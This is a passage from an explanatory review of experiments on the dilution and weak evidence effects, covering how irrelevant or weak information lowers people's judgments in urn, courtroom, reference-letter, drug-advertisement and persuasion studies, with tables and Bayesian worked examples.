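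Dilution in this task means getting fewer answers right with two helpful halves of a face than with the better half alone. Students were on average 1.4 percentage points more accurate with the whole face when the halves were aligned, but 1.9 points less accurate when they were misaligned. Dilution was clearest for misaligned faces with one strong half and one weak half. When the face was aligned and both halves were weak, students did better than with either half alone.

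Neither Bayes' rule nor averaging alone can produce both results. If people combined the halves by Bayes' rule, adding a second helpful half would never reduce accuracy. If they averaged the halves, adding the second would never raise accuracy above what the better half gives by itself.

The difference between aligned and misaligned faces is more reliable than the finding that accuracy fell below that of the better half. The researchers identified each student's better half from that student's own results, but each student saw each half alone only four times, once per block of trials. With so few trials, the higher of the two scores tends to be inflated by luck, which makes dilution look larger. This bias affects aligned and misaligned faces equally.

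Hotaling and colleagues propose a sampling model to explain the results. In the model, a marker starts midway between two finish lines, one for Jones and one for Smith. The viewer looks at one half of the face at a time, and each glance moves the marker one step towards a line. A glance at a strong half usually moves it towards the correct line, while a glance at a weak half does so only slightly more often than not. The viewer answers when the marker reaches a line.

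Every glance counts as one step, whichever half it lands on. A glance at the weak half therefore takes the place of a more reliable glance at the strong half, even though the weak half also favours the right answer. If *p* is the chance that a step goes the right way and each line is *θ* steps from the start, the chance of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^θ)

In the model that best fitted the students' answers and response times, θ was 6.76, and *p* was 0.64 for a strong half and 0.54 for a weak one. With these values, predicted accuracy is 98% for the strong half alone. If students divide their attention equally between a strong half and a weak one, *p* falls to 0.59 and predicted accuracy falls to 92%.

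The model includes a third source of evidence to account for the improvement with aligned faces. Sometimes the viewer takes in the face as a whole and combines the halves correctly. For a strong half and a weak half, this gives a *p* of about 0.68, which is better than either half alone. In the fitted model, viewers do this in 30% of glances at an aligned face and never with a misaligned one. Two weak halves in an aligned face then give about 80% accuracy, compared with 75% for one weak half.

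The model fits the pattern of results well, but its percentages don't reliably measure attention. In an earlier analysis of what appears to be the same experiment, Hotaling and colleagues estimated that viewers took in the whole face in 63% of glances at aligned faces and 37% at misaligned ones. That analysis also included upside-down faces. Like misaligned faces, these should be harder to take in as a whole, but turning faces upside down had no effect on dilution. The researchers suggest that the students may not have been treating the blends as normal faces.

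*The effects of non-diagnostic information on confidence and decision making* (Kohl, Sauer and colleagues, 2024) describes another visual task, in which white pixels were the irrelevant information. People watched a flickering grid and judged whether it had more blue or more orange pixels. The more common colour made up either 55% or 52% of the coloured pixels. White pixels filled none, a sixth, a third or half of the grid.

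People reported high confidence about 60% of the time when the grid had no white pixels, and about 30% of the time when half of it was white. They also became less accurate and generally slower. The effects were similar whether the white pixels replaced coloured ones or were added by enlarging the grid, so the loss of coloured pixels was not the main cause. Accuracy and speed changed in the same way in a second experiment, where people didn't report their confidence.

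Kohl and colleagues interpret this with the doubt-scaling model, in which the viewer keeps three running counts, one for blue, one for orange and one for evidence that favours neither. A higher third count means lower confidence, and if it reaches its limit first, the viewer guesses. As the model predicts, quick answers became less accurate relative to slow ones as the number of white pixels increased.

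However, Kohl and colleagues acknowledge that the white pixels might have made the colours harder to see. If so, participants would have been at least partly right to be less confident. The dilution in bead tasks is different, because participants could still see every earlier bead or had already used it to make a judgment.

### When the first judgment is the mistake

Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, ran five experiments in which each judgment had a correct answer, so they could tell which judgments were wrong. As in earlier studies, people thought the evidence was weaker when a diagnostic item came with a nondiagnostic one. But their judgments of the two items together were fairly accurate. The difference arose because people overestimated the diagnostic item when it appeared alone.

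The researchers' explanation is that people who see one item pointing strongly towards a conclusion assume that the item they cannot see points the same way. Seeing that the second item is neutral then corrects this assumption. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, an earlier report of this work, used simple images and asked people to judge likelihood ratios directly, so that the researchers could check how accurate each judgment was.

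Guessing what a missing item of evidence would show, and then counting that guess as further evidence, is an error because it counts the same evidence twice. If the first item makes a conclusion 90% likely, the missing item probably supports that conclusion too, but the only reason to think so is the first item, which the 90% already includes.

This account might apply to Robert. A reader who knows only that he studies three hours a week may picture a lazy student who also skips lectures, and the details about tennis and cheerfulness may then make him seem more ordinary. The account does not explain the bead results, because Shanteau's participants had already underestimated the evidence from the first two beads, answering 69.3% instead of 84.5%, and the neutral beads made their error larger.

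### Clues in a theft investigation

Real evidence rarely resembles beads drawn from an urn, and experiments with realistic descriptions usually lack known odds. Albertazzi and colleagues gave a detective story the same probabilities as an urn task. Their 379 participants judged which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, or which of two urns a series of balls had come from. The introduction gave one piece of evidence for each side. Participants then received ten more clues or balls and reported a probability after each one. They earned more money for more accurate reports.

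In every round, there was a 45% chance of evidence for the true answer, a 30% chance of evidence for the false one and a 25% chance of an irrelevant signal. A piece of real evidence therefore had a likelihood ratio of 45/30, or 1.5. The participants knew these figures, and a computer drew the signals at random, so nobody had to wonder why the experimenter had chosen a particular clue. The three groups differed in how they saw the information:

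- **Story:** Real evidence named one of the suspects, and irrelevant clues described the investigation without mentioning either.
- **Urn:** Balls of two colours served as evidence, and white balls, equally common in both urns, were irrelevant.
- **Story No Info:** The story and the real evidence were the same as in the Story group, but a message that there was no new information replaced each irrelevant clue.

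The table shows how people responded to the irrelevant signals, which should not have changed the probabilities they reported. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, and the average change includes unchanged reports as zeros.

| | Story | Urn | Story No Info |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 128 | 139 | 112 |
| How often people changed their report | 76.3% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| Average change | 0.142 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
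| People who best fit a rule of no change | 46.9% | 65.5% | 83.0% |
| People who best fit a rule of returning to 0.5 | 36.7% | 21.6% | 8.9% |

The size of the changes is more informative than their frequency. Participants entered each probability on a slider that had no marker until they clicked, so repeating an answer meant finding the same spot again. This probably accounts for many of the small changes in the Story No Info group, where people had learned nothing that could have changed their minds, but it cannot explain why changes in the Story group were nearly three times as large on average.

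Many of the larger changes were resets, in which a person moved to exactly 0.5. People in the Story group did this even from probabilities far from 0.5. When one suspect led by one to four pieces of evidence, resets were 15 to 28 percentage points more common in the Story group than in the Story No Info group. The Urn group also had fewer resets than the Story group at each of these levels, but those differences could have been due to chance.

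The last two rows of the table come from matching each participant to the rule that best described all ten of their reports. The rules in both rows allowed for people who responded too strongly or too weakly to real evidence. The remaining participants fitted cruder rules, in which any piece of real evidence made them certain. Over a third of the Story group fitted the reset rule, so resets were a habit for some people.

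People who reset also seem to have lost what they had learned earlier. When they next saw real evidence, their reports were close to what someone starting again from 0.5 would have reported. If they had reset only to report that a clue was useless, they should have returned to their old belief, adjusted for the new evidence. Their reports were 19 percentage points away from that prediction in the Story group and 16 in the Urn group.

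Resets are hard to reconcile with averaging, which moves a judgment only part of the way to the neutral point. They can also pull a group's average toward 50% when no individual is averaging. If a random quarter of Shanteau's participants had returned to 50% after each mixed pair while the others stayed where they were, the average would have fallen from 69.3% to 64.5% and then to 60.9%. This possibility makes LaBella and Koehler's result less surprising, since about two-thirds of the Urn group fitted the rule of no change. But a minority who reset cannot account for Lopes's finding that most revisions failed to go in the right direction.

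Albertazzi and colleagues did not establish why people choose 0.5. Random errors in using the slider would not cluster at one value. Irrelevant clues may make people unsure how to interpret all the evidence they have seen, but uncertainty alone should make their reports less extreme without moving them to exactly 0.5. People may also stop trusting the stated odds and play safe, since a report of 0.5 earns the same amount whichever suspect is guilty. Some resets would then be decisions about payment rather than changes of belief, though this explanation fits less easily with how long the resets' effects lasted.

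People in the Story No Info group almost never reset, even though they read the same story and had the same chance to reconsider in the same rounds. The content of the irrelevant clues therefore caused the resets in the Story group. The practical implication agrees with Kemmelmeier's finding that removing useless facts works better than asking people to recognize them. The Story group already knew that clues naming neither suspect were equally likely whoever was guilty, but this knowledge did not prevent the resets.

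To estimate how much resets might delay decisions, Albertazzi and colleagues simulated people who keep collecting clues until they are confident enough to act. The simulated people followed Bayes' rule exactly when given real evidence, but after an irrelevant clue they reset their estimate to 0.5 as often as the participants in each group had. The table shows the median number of clues they needed.

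| Confidence needed | Bayes' rule | Story No Info | Urn | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 14 | 17 | 17 |
| 90% | 26 | 28 | 36 | 39 |
| 95% | 40 | 42 | 61 | 74 |

The delay grows with the confidence required, because building more confidence leaves more opportunities for it to fall along the way. Reaching 80% takes a lead of four pieces of evidence, while reaching 95% takes a lead of eight. Someone could therefore postpone an unwelcome conclusion by supplying true but irrelevant details.

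The longer delays are the least certain part of the simulation. It assumes that people keep resetting at the same rate for dozens of clues, but the participants saw only ten and might have learned to ignore the useless ones. The experiment also produced only 28 cases where an irrelevant signal arrived when one side was ahead by five or more, so there is little evidence about how often people reset when they are close to 95%.

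## When a weak argument is a good reason to believe less

In Albertazzi and colleagues' theft investigation, participants knew that a computer had drawn the clues at random. Outside experiments, people usually get information because someone chose to pass it on, and they can learn from that choice. They may infer that a fact probably matters because a speaker mentioned it, or that a persuader who offers a weak argument probably has no better one. Either inference can make a more moderate judgment reasonable, but only under certain conditions.

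### Assuming that a remark is relevant

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow unstated rules, one of which is to say only what is relevant. A reader who expects an experimenter to follow this rule will assume that Robert's tennis has something to do with his grades and try to work out what.

Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested this idea by asking people to judge a product. Irrelevant details weakened the effect of both good and bad information about it, except among the half of participants who had first read a warning that some of the information might not be relevant to their task. Igou and Bless concluded that conversational rules cause part of the dilution effect.

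Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger found in 1996 that cancelling the assumption of relevance removed dilution only among people who expected to justify their judgments. This suggests a kinder reading of Tetlock and Boettger's earlier finding that accountability increased dilution. People who must defend a judgment may try harder to find a use for everything they were told.

Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, rejected the whole conversational explanation. He reanalysed Igou and Bless's data and found at most weak support for it. He found none in his own experiment with 224 people or in his meta-analysis of the available studies. In the experiment, only people with a strong preference for order and simplicity (a high "need for structure") showed dilution. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*,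 defended the original study and pointed out limits to Kemmelmeier's alternative, but Kemmelmeier was not persuaded.

Other evidence also suggests that the assumption of relevance is not the whole cause. *Consumers' Beliefs about Product Benefits* (Meyvis and Janiszewski, 2002) found that irrelevant details weakened people's beliefs about a product even after they had acknowledged that the details were irrelevant.

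The assumption is also limited because it does not tell the reader whether a fact should raise or lower the forecast. Someone who is sure that Robert's tennis matters, but cannot tell whether it is a good or a bad sign, has no more reason to raise the forecast than to lower it. A more moderate forecast makes sense only if the reader has some further reason to think the speaker meant the fact as a qualification.

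### Irrelevant testimony in a murder case

Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, had witnesses supply the facts to try to keep participants from treating them as coming from the experimenter. Participants read a shortened version of a real Paris case in which a man called Siem was accused of an assault that led to another man's death. They rated how likely it was that he had committed the assault, read further testimony, and rated it again.

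The diagnostic testimony was that Siem had quarrelled with the victim about drugs and had threatened him several times. The irrelevant testimony was that he took long strides and wore brightly coloured clothes. In two of the four groups, a respected social worker reported the threats. When the irrelevant details were included in these groups, they came from a drug user with a severe personality disorder. The other two groups read the same statements as additional information with no named source. The table shows the average ratings, from 0 to 100, of the 185 people kept in the analysis.

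| Testimony | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats, no named source | 60.7 | 69.9 | +9.3 |
| Threats and irrelevant details, no named source | 64.4 | 69.2 | +4.8 |
| Threats, from a witness | 59.0 | 66.3 | +7.4 |
| Threats and irrelevant details, from witnesses | 62.7 | 61.3 | −1.4 |

Madsen and colleagues concluded that dilution does not depend on conversation, because it occurs even when the experimenter is not the source. But their study is fairly weak evidence for dilution. Before reading any testimony, the groups that read irrelevant details gave ratings almost four points higher than the others, which accounts for much of the difference in how far their ratings moved. Their final ratings were only about three points lower on average, a gap that chance could easily produce in groups of this size.

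It is also hard to avoid the assumption of relevance in a courtroom. Jurors may expect that whoever called a witness had a reason. The participants also knew that the researchers had shortened the case considerably, so they could have assumed that what remained was important.

In a second study, 100 people estimated how convinced a juror would be, first by the diagnostic testimony alone and then with the irrelevant testimony added. When the social worker reported the threats, the estimate rose from 57.4 to 71.6, then fell to 63.8 after the unreliable witness's remarks about clothes and walking. When the witnesses swapped roles, the irrelevant testimony made no reliable difference. Madsen and colleagues inferred that irrelevant facts dilute only when they come from an unreliable source. But in the swapped version, the unreliable witness's report of the threats had lowered the estimate from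 64.2 to 56.1, so there was no increase for the irrelevant testimony to dilute. Telling the two explanations apart would require a version in which both witnesses are reliable.

Of the 30 participants who explained their estimates for the version with dilution, 11 thought the second witness would make no difference and 13 thought she would. One wrote that the prosecution might lose credibility by calling someone with nothing substantial to say. This participant was drawing a conclusion about the side that presented the testimony, rather than searching the testimony for a hidden meaning.

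### When a persuader has nothing better

Suppose a listener thinks a claim is 50% likely to be true, and an advocate for the claim may have a strong argument, a weak one, both or neither. The strong argument is available with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The weak one is available with probability 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.5 if it is false, independently of the strong one. The advocate has time for only one argument and uses the strong one whenever it is available.

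The listener therefore hears the weak argument only if it is available and the strong one is not. The probability of this is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 if it is false. The likelihood ratio is 0.12 ÷ 0.40, or 0.3, so the listener's belief should fall from 50% to 23%.

| What the advocate does | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Belief afterwards |
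|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the strong argument | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Gives the weak argument | 0.12 | 0.40 | 23% |
| Has no argument to give | 0.08 | 0.40 | 17% |

The weak argument still supports the claim. If the listener had asked a researcher to check only whether that argument holds, a positive answer would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.5, or 1.2, and would raise belief to 54.5%. Belief falls in the advocate's case because the listener also learns that the strong argument is missing.

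The table also shows that the weak argument is better for the advocate than silence if the listener knows the advocate had a chance to speak. Offering it is a mistake only if the listener would not otherwise have noticed that an argument was missing.

The inference is weaker if the advocate chooses badly. An advocate who picks at random when both arguments are available will sometimes give the weak one while holding the strong one, so hearing the weak argument from this advocate should lower belief only to 44%.

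### An error or a sensible inference?

Fernbach, Darlow and Sloman named the weak evidence effect in 2011 and considered it an error. The question about electric cars comes from the first of their five experiments. In that experiment, weak reasons like the tax credit lowered people's forecasts, even though a separate group judged the same reasons to be supportive.

The effect also influenced choices about money. Scharfenberg (2011), in *The "Weak Evidence Effect"*, describes an online experiment with 98 people about a month before the 2010 American midterm elections. Some read that Colorado's largest newspaper had endorsed the Republican candidate in a close race in the state. According to Brown University, participants could take $10 for certain or gamble on receiving $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. Those who had read about the endorsement were less willing to gamble.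 In another experiment, people were less willing to bet that milk would spoil if they read that the refrigerator had lost power for half an hour.

Fernbach and colleagues argue that people concentrate on the cause they are given and overlook other causes. A reader thinking about one newspaper endorsement may not think about the economy or the president's popularity. Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that participants in all five experiments had to decide quickly and intuitively, which would make such neglect more likely.

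Commenters on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, an online discussion of the paper by Fernbach and colleagues, objected that someone who offers weak evidence probably has nothing stronger. Fernbach and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and according to their abstract, their second experiment ruled it out. Another commenter noted that a bill offering only $250 towards an electric car suggests that Congress has little enthusiasm for electric cars. That inference is about Congress, not the speaker, so it would be reasonable whoever mentioned the bill.

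The objection is less convincing for some of their materials than for others. Nobody in the refrigerator story is trying to persuade the reader that the milk will spoil. The election question doesn't present the endorsement as the best evidence for a national Republican victory, and readers had plenty of other information about the election. Neglect of other causes seems a better explanation in these cases.

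McKenzie, Lee and Chen studied how people respond to hearing both sides of a dispute, a setting that suits the other explanation better. In the four experiments in *When negative evidence increases confidence*, a case that people independently judged to be weak support for one side often increased confidence in the other side. The stronger the case people had already heard for that other side, the more likely this was.

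Their explanation is that people compare a case with a minimum acceptable strength rather than with zero:

change in confidence = weight × (strength of the case − minimum acceptable strength)

If a defence has a strength of 0.2 and the listener requires at least 0.3, the defence lowers the listener's confidence in the defendant's innocence. A strong prosecution case raises this minimum, perhaps because an innocent defendant should have an answer to it. McKenzie and colleagues also found that the minimum depends on bias. When it was clear that nobody had selected the evidence to favour one side, a weak case raised confidence in the side it supported. An account based only on forgotten causes would not predict this.

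The Bayesian example gives a reason for such a minimum. An argument is at the minimum if it is equally likely to be the best one available whether the claim is true or false. A stronger argument raises belief in the claim, and a weaker one lowers it.

### The Stick Contest

Arguments about trials and policies have no agreed strength, so it is hard to tell whether someone has drawn the right conclusion from them. Barnett and colleagues instead designed a game that uses sticks as evidence. A judge must decide whether five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long, average more or less than five inches. One contestant wins money if the judge says "longer" and the other if the judge says "shorter". Both contestants can see all the sticks, and each shows the judge one. They cannot lie about its length, and the judge knows what each contestant wants.

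Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a six-inch stick. If someone had picked the stick at random, it would raise the probability of "longer" from 50% to about 58%. But if the judge is sure that the contestant has shown the longest stick, the other four must all be shorter than six inches. The probability of "longer" is then only about 4%.

Barnett and colleagues use a model of a pragmatic listener, meaning one who takes the speaker's aims into account. The model starts with a literal judge, who treats every stick as a random draw. The chance that a contestant shows a particular stick is then:

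P(show this stick) ∝ (literal judge's belief in the contestant's side after seeing it)^β

The parameter β measures the contestant's bias. When β is 0, the contestant is equally likely to show any of the five sticks, and as β grows, the contestant becomes more likely to show the most persuasive one. The pragmatic judge uses these probabilities in Bayes' rule, comparing how likely the contestant would have been to show this stick if the hidden sticks were long with how likely if they were short.

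The experiment's 723 participants first saw an example set of sticks, measuring 2, 4, 7, 8 and 9 inches, and chose the stick that each contestant would show first. They then judged a different, hidden set. Each participant saw one stick from the first contestant and gave a judgment from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral and higher numbers favoured that contestant.

Two-thirds of the participants had expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these people saw a weak one, only an inch from the midpoint on the contestant's side, their judgments averaged 34.7, well below neutral. The remaining third, who had expected something less than the strongest stick, averaged 50.1. An earlier sample of 708 people showed the same pattern, and those who expected the strongest stick averaged 37.5.

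This is good evidence that the weak evidence effect depends on what people expect of the speaker. Neglect of other causes cannot explain it, because the task involves none. But Barnett and colleagues did not assign the expectations at random, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, since both groups did about equally well on consistency checks. A more serious limitation is that everyone had just thought about which stick a contestant would choose. People without this prompt may be less likely to consider the speaker's choice.

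Barnett and colleagues also compared the pragmatic model with others that ignore the speaker's choice. In the table, a model's score falls as it fits the judgments better and rises with its complexity, so lower is better.

| Model | How the judge treats the evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Simple adjustment | Any supporting stick raises belief | 57.7 |
| Minimum acceptable strength | A supporting stick below a threshold lowers belief | −13.3 |
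| Pragmatic, same for everyone | All judges allow for the contestant's bias | −13.3 |
| Pragmatic, depending on expectations | The mix of pragmatic and literal judgment depends on which stick the person expected | −16.4 |

The simple adjustment model clearly fails. The last model has the best score, but its lead over McKenzie's threshold model is only about 3, which is small when each score has a standard error of more than 9. It was the only model that could use people's answers from the first part of the experiment. A threshold model with a higher threshold for people who expected strong evidence might have done just as well. The comparison is therefore better evidence that expectations play a role than that the pragmatic model's calculation is right.

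The calculation may also explain less of the drop than the fit suggests. In one set of fits, β averaged about 2, which makes contestants only moderately biased. With that value, reasoning about the contestant's choice lowers the judgment after a six-inch stick from 58% to roughly 48%. The model comes close to the observed 34.7% because it also subtracts 13 points from every judgment, an adjustment Barnett and colleagues included to allow for how people use the slider.

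### Faint praise

A letter of reference is an everyday example of the same inference. If a mathematics teacher recommends a student for a mathematics degree by writing that he is punctual, the reader will wonder why the letter does not mention mathematics.

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, distinguish three things that a referee might do: say that the student is good at mathematics, say that he is not, or leave the subject out. Leaving it out is evidence against the student if:

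P(no mention, if he is good) < P(no mention, if he is not good)

This should hold for a referee who knows the student's ability, wants to help and will not lie, but it should not hold for one who knows nothing about the student's mathematics, because that referee would leave the subject out however good or bad the student was at it.

Ninety-five students at Cardiff University read an application from a fictional pupil called James and were asked whether he should receive a place to study mathematics. One group read a weak argument from his mathematics teacher, that James was punctual and tried to look smart. A second group read the same argument from a tutor who met him once a term. A third group read a strong argument from the teacher, praising James's ability to analyse proofs, before the weak one.

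The weak argument lowered ratings when the teacher gave it alone but raised them when it followed the teacher's strong argument. These two results differ clearly. The weak argument had no reliable effect when it came from the tutor, but the difference between teacher and tutor is less certain. It passed the usual threshold for statistical significance only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

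The strong argument had brought the average rating to 77.5, and mild praise then raised it further. If participants had averaged the arguments, the mild praise would have diluted the strong argument and lowered the rating, as weaker samples of machine parts did for most of Lopes's students. The Bayesian account predicts no fall, because the teacher has already covered the important subject. Harris and colleagues suggest that people average less when they can easily see which side a piece of evidence supports. However, participants gave a new rating immediately after each argument, so some may have raised theirs just because they had read another compliment.

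Harris and colleagues also asked participants how likely the referee would be to mention James's ability if he were good at mathematics and if he were not. Predictions calculated from these answers, without fitting the model to the data, had a correlation of 0.43 with the actual ratings. That is respectable for individual judgments, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained. Nearly everyone's answers satisfied the inequality, including those of people who had read the tutor's letter, so it does little to separate people who should lower their rating from people who should not.

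### Neutral sources and advocates

These accounts explain many cases in which weak support lowers belief, but they don't justify the resets in the theft investigation, because the evidence there was drawn at random rather than chosen by someone who might have had a reason to leave out something better.

They also apply unevenly to dilution, since a listener who has already heard a strong argument knows that the advocate had one. If the listener expected only one strong argument, adding a weak one should strengthen the case. But if the listener expected a second strong argument, hearing a weak one instead suggests that the advocate probably doesn't have another strong one. The table extends the earlier example to both situations. The neutral source has checked each argument separately and reports it regardless of what other arguments there are.

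| What the listener hears | Belief if the source is neutral | Belief if the source is an advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak argument alone | 54.5% | 23% |
| Strong argument alone | 80% | 80% |
| Strong, then weak, with no second strong argument expected | 83% | 83% |
| Strong, then weak, when a second strong argument was as likely as the first | 83% | 54.5% |

In the last row, the advocate has a second turn with a new pair of possible arguments, available with the same probabilities as before. The strong argument takes the odds to 4 to 1, and the weak one multiplies them by 0.3. The listener has good reason to be much less confident than someone who heard only the strong argument and did not know there would be a second turn.

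We should therefore expect weak support from a neutral source to raise belief slightly, and weak support from an advocate to lower it when the listener expected something stronger. Irrelevant facts should leave belief unchanged if the source is neutral, but can lower it if an advocate uses them in place of an argument. If people were only averaging the evidence, belief would fall by the same amount with either source. A fair test would give people identical evidence and vary only whether an advocate or a random draw selected it. The same distinction matters when advocates argue before an AI judge.

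The predictions also differ when an opponent chooses the argument. Sloman suggested to Brown University that people could undermine a position by emphasising its weakest argument. If listeners focus on what they hear and forget the rest, this should work no matter who raises the argument. But if they are reasoning about the speaker's choice, it should fail once they realise the speaker is an opponent, who has every reason to leave out the better arguments.

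## Weak points added to strong ones in advertising, court and auditing

Patients, jurors and auditors make judgments with real consequences, unlike laboratory participants estimating Robert's grades. The companies and lawyers who supply their information often care about the outcome. Researchers have looked for dilution using real advertisements, criminal cases and working auditors, although few of their participants had a personal stake in the answer.

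### Side effects in drug advertisements

The United States and New Zealand are the only countries that let companies advertise prescription drugs to the public. American television commercials for these drugs usually include a long list of side effects, which can range from suicidal thoughts to dry mouth. In *The unintended consequences of argument dilution in direct-to-consumer drug advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) tested whether the minor side effects make the whole list less alarming, using six experiments with 3,059 American participants.

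The largest experiment used a real 78-second commercial for Cymbalta, a depression drug. Half of the 804 participants heard the whole commercial, and the other half heard a version without the three seconds that mention nausea, dry mouth and constipation. Both groups then rated the severity of the side effects from 1 to 7. The table shows the results of this experiment and four others, in which participants read about a drug instead.

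| Drug | Format | Severity, serious side effects only | Severity, serious and minor | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta | Audio commercial | 5.62 | 5.43 | 0.17 |
| Lunesta | Print advertisement | 4.41 | 4.09 | 0.25 |
| Abilify | One-page fact box | 5.74 | 5.33 | 0.37 |
| Concerta | Advertisement text | 5.47 | 5.13 | 0.30 |
| Xylopinol (fictional) | Short description | 5.85 | 5.52 | 0.33 |

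Pooling these with the sixth experiment gave a modest average difference of 0.285 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.37). If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who saw only the serious side effects would give the higher rating about 58% of the time.

The severity question has the same ambiguity as Lopes's machine parts. Someone asked how serious a drug's side effects are might describe the typical side effect, which does become milder when dry mouth is added to the list. But an extra side effect cannot make a drug safer overall, and participants who read the longer lists still rated the overall risk of using the drug lower in all four experiments that asked about it. In the Concerta experiment, they rated the drug as safer to take.

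Participants might still have had a reason to be reassured by the longer list. A list that includes even dry mouth looks complete, whereas someone who reads only about liver damage and memory loss may wonder what else the company left out. This resembles Sanborn and colleagues' explanation of dilution. The experiments cannot rule out this possibility, because participants did not know that the researchers had shortened the list.

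Distraction is a less likely explanation, because people who heard the full Cymbalta commercial remembered more of its serious side effects than people who heard the shorter one (3.2 compared with 2.8 on average). Among people who heard the shorter version, those who remembered more serious side effects also rated the drug as more dangerous. There was no reliable difference of this kind among people who heard the full version.

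In the Xylopinol experiment, a third group read the complete list with the serious side effects in large red type. Their average severity rating was 5.84, almost the same as in the group that read only the serious ones. Sivanathan and Kakkar see this as evidence that people average the side effects and that the red type gave the serious ones more weight. However, red type might make any side effect seem more dangerous. A group that read only the serious side effects, also in red, would have tested this.

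The effect on the drug's appeal is less certain. The researchers combined three answers into one score: how likely participants would be to buy the drug if they needed one, how effective they thought it was, and how its price should compare with the market average. In the Cymbalta, Lunesta and Xylopinol experiments, the longer list had no direct effect on this score. People who considered the side effects milder did find the drugs more appealing, and Sivanathan and Kakkar infer from this that the longer list raised appeal indirectly. But finding a drug appealing could instead lead people to play down its side effects. The estimated indirect effects were also so small that a direct comparison between groups of 200 would probably not detect them.

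In *More risks can feel less risky*, a commentary published with the study, Zikmund-Fisher (2017) called the result counterintuitive and noted that American advertisements must disclose each specific side-effect risk. However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets television and radio commercials state only the major risks if they tell people where to find the rest. A rule completed in 2023 requires commercials to present the major risks clearly, conspicuously and neutrally. In September 2025, the agency announced plans to remove the option of referring people elsewhere. That would give viewers more information, but if the results above hold for television, longer lists could also make some drugs seem safer. Emphasising the serious risks, as in the Xylopinol experiment, might avoid this without leaving any risks out.

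### What the buyer is looking for

Meyvis and Janiszewski found dilution in beliefs about products and attribute it to how people search for information. Buyers look for signs that a product will provide the benefit they want and put everything else in a single category, "not confirming", which includes both irrelevant facts and evidence that the product will fail.

Suppose someone who wants comfortable shoes reads that a pair has soft soles and that the manufacturer is based in Oregon. The location is not a sign of comfort, so it counts against the shoes. If the same person were looking for signs of discomfort, the location would not confirm those either, and the shoes should seem more comfortable. Simple averaging predicts no such difference, because a neutral fact has the same value whatever the reader is looking for. Meyvis and Janiszewski found that dilution depends on whether people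 have the desired benefit in mind when they read about the product.

Irrelevant reasons can have a similar effect when they come from other customers. *The effect of irrelevant preference arguments on consumer choice* (Simonson, Nowlis and Simonson, 1993) found that people were less likely to choose an option after reading someone else's reason for preferring it, if that reason did not apply to them. They were more likely to choose an option after reading an irrelevant reason for rejecting it.

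*Positively useless*, a series of studies of online reviews, found that adding an irrelevant review to a set of positive ones made people like a product more, but only if the irrelevant review had a poor rating, such as one star. If readers were averaging the reviews, a one-star review should have made them like the product less. The result makes more sense if readers consider what the reviewer chose to complain about. Like the prosecutor with one feeble witness, a customer who hated the product but can only complain about something trivial has probably not found a serious fault.

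This inference cannot explain every case in which negative information helps a product. In *When Blemishing Leads to Blossoming*, Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala (2012) found that a small amount of negative information could make people like a product more when the rest of what they read about it was positive. This happened when they processed the information with little effort, which is when people seem least likely to analyse a seller's motives.

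### Why presenters include weak points

Advertisers and campaigners use many weak points, which is odd if weak points reduce the effect of strong ones. Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2012), in *The Presenter's Paradox*, argue that people add up the value of the items when they prepare a presentation but average it when they evaluate one. In their experiments, some participants chose whether to add a weak extra to a strong item. Others saw the item either with or without the extra, and rated it or said what they would pay.

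| Strong item | Weak extra | Evaluation without the extra | Evaluation with the extra | Presenters who included the extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod and cover | One free song | $242 | $177 | 92% |
| Hotel with a five-star pool | Three-star restaurant | $109 a night | $92 a night | 72% |
| $750 fine for littering | Two hours of community service | 5.8 out of 7 for severity | 5.2 | 86% |
| $1,750 scholarship | $15 for textbooks | 4.3 out of 7 for generosity | 3.3 | 64% |

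The iPod result implies that adding a free song lowers the value of a music player by $65, which is too much to take literally, and it comes from only 42 evaluators. The hotel result may reflect reasonable judgment. A guest who reads only about the pool could imagine an equally good restaurant, and learning that the restaurant has three stars is a legitimate reason to pay less.

The fine and the scholarship are stronger examples because nothing about them is hidden. A student who receives $1,765 is better off than one who receives $1,750. But the researchers asked how generous the scholarship was, and a student might reasonably see a separate $15 award as a sign of stinginess.

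The two roles also differed in a way unrelated to presenting, because presenters compared both versions of the package while each evaluator saw only one. Later research found that people like a bundle more when they can compare it with the same item sold alone. Evaluators might therefore have made the presenters' choice if they had seen both versions, since nobody comparing the two scholarships would prefer the smaller one.

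Weaver and colleagues have some evidence that how people think about a package also matters. When they told evaluators to memorise the separate parts, the evaluations looked more like a sum of those parts. Presenters who had to consider the "big picture" became better at predicting evaluators' reactions.

Weaver, Hock and Garcia (2014), in *"Top 10" reasons*, compared real campaigns that listed ten reasons to do something with versions containing only the best reasons. One list, from the US National Institutes of Health, gave reasons to quit smoking and mentioned both heart attacks and better-smelling clothes. Smokers who saw only the two strongest reasons rated their inclination to quit at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for those who saw all ten.

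The effects in this series shrink as the samples grow. The difference was about 0.75 standard deviations among the 34 smokers, 0.39 among 107 students who read reasons to vote, and 0.29 among 223 people who read either one reason or ten for attending the University of Michigan. The last figure is very close to Sivanathan and Kakkar's average for drug advertisements, so it is probably the best guide to the size of the effect. None of these studies measured what people did afterwards, such as whether the smokers quit.

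### When more arguments persuade

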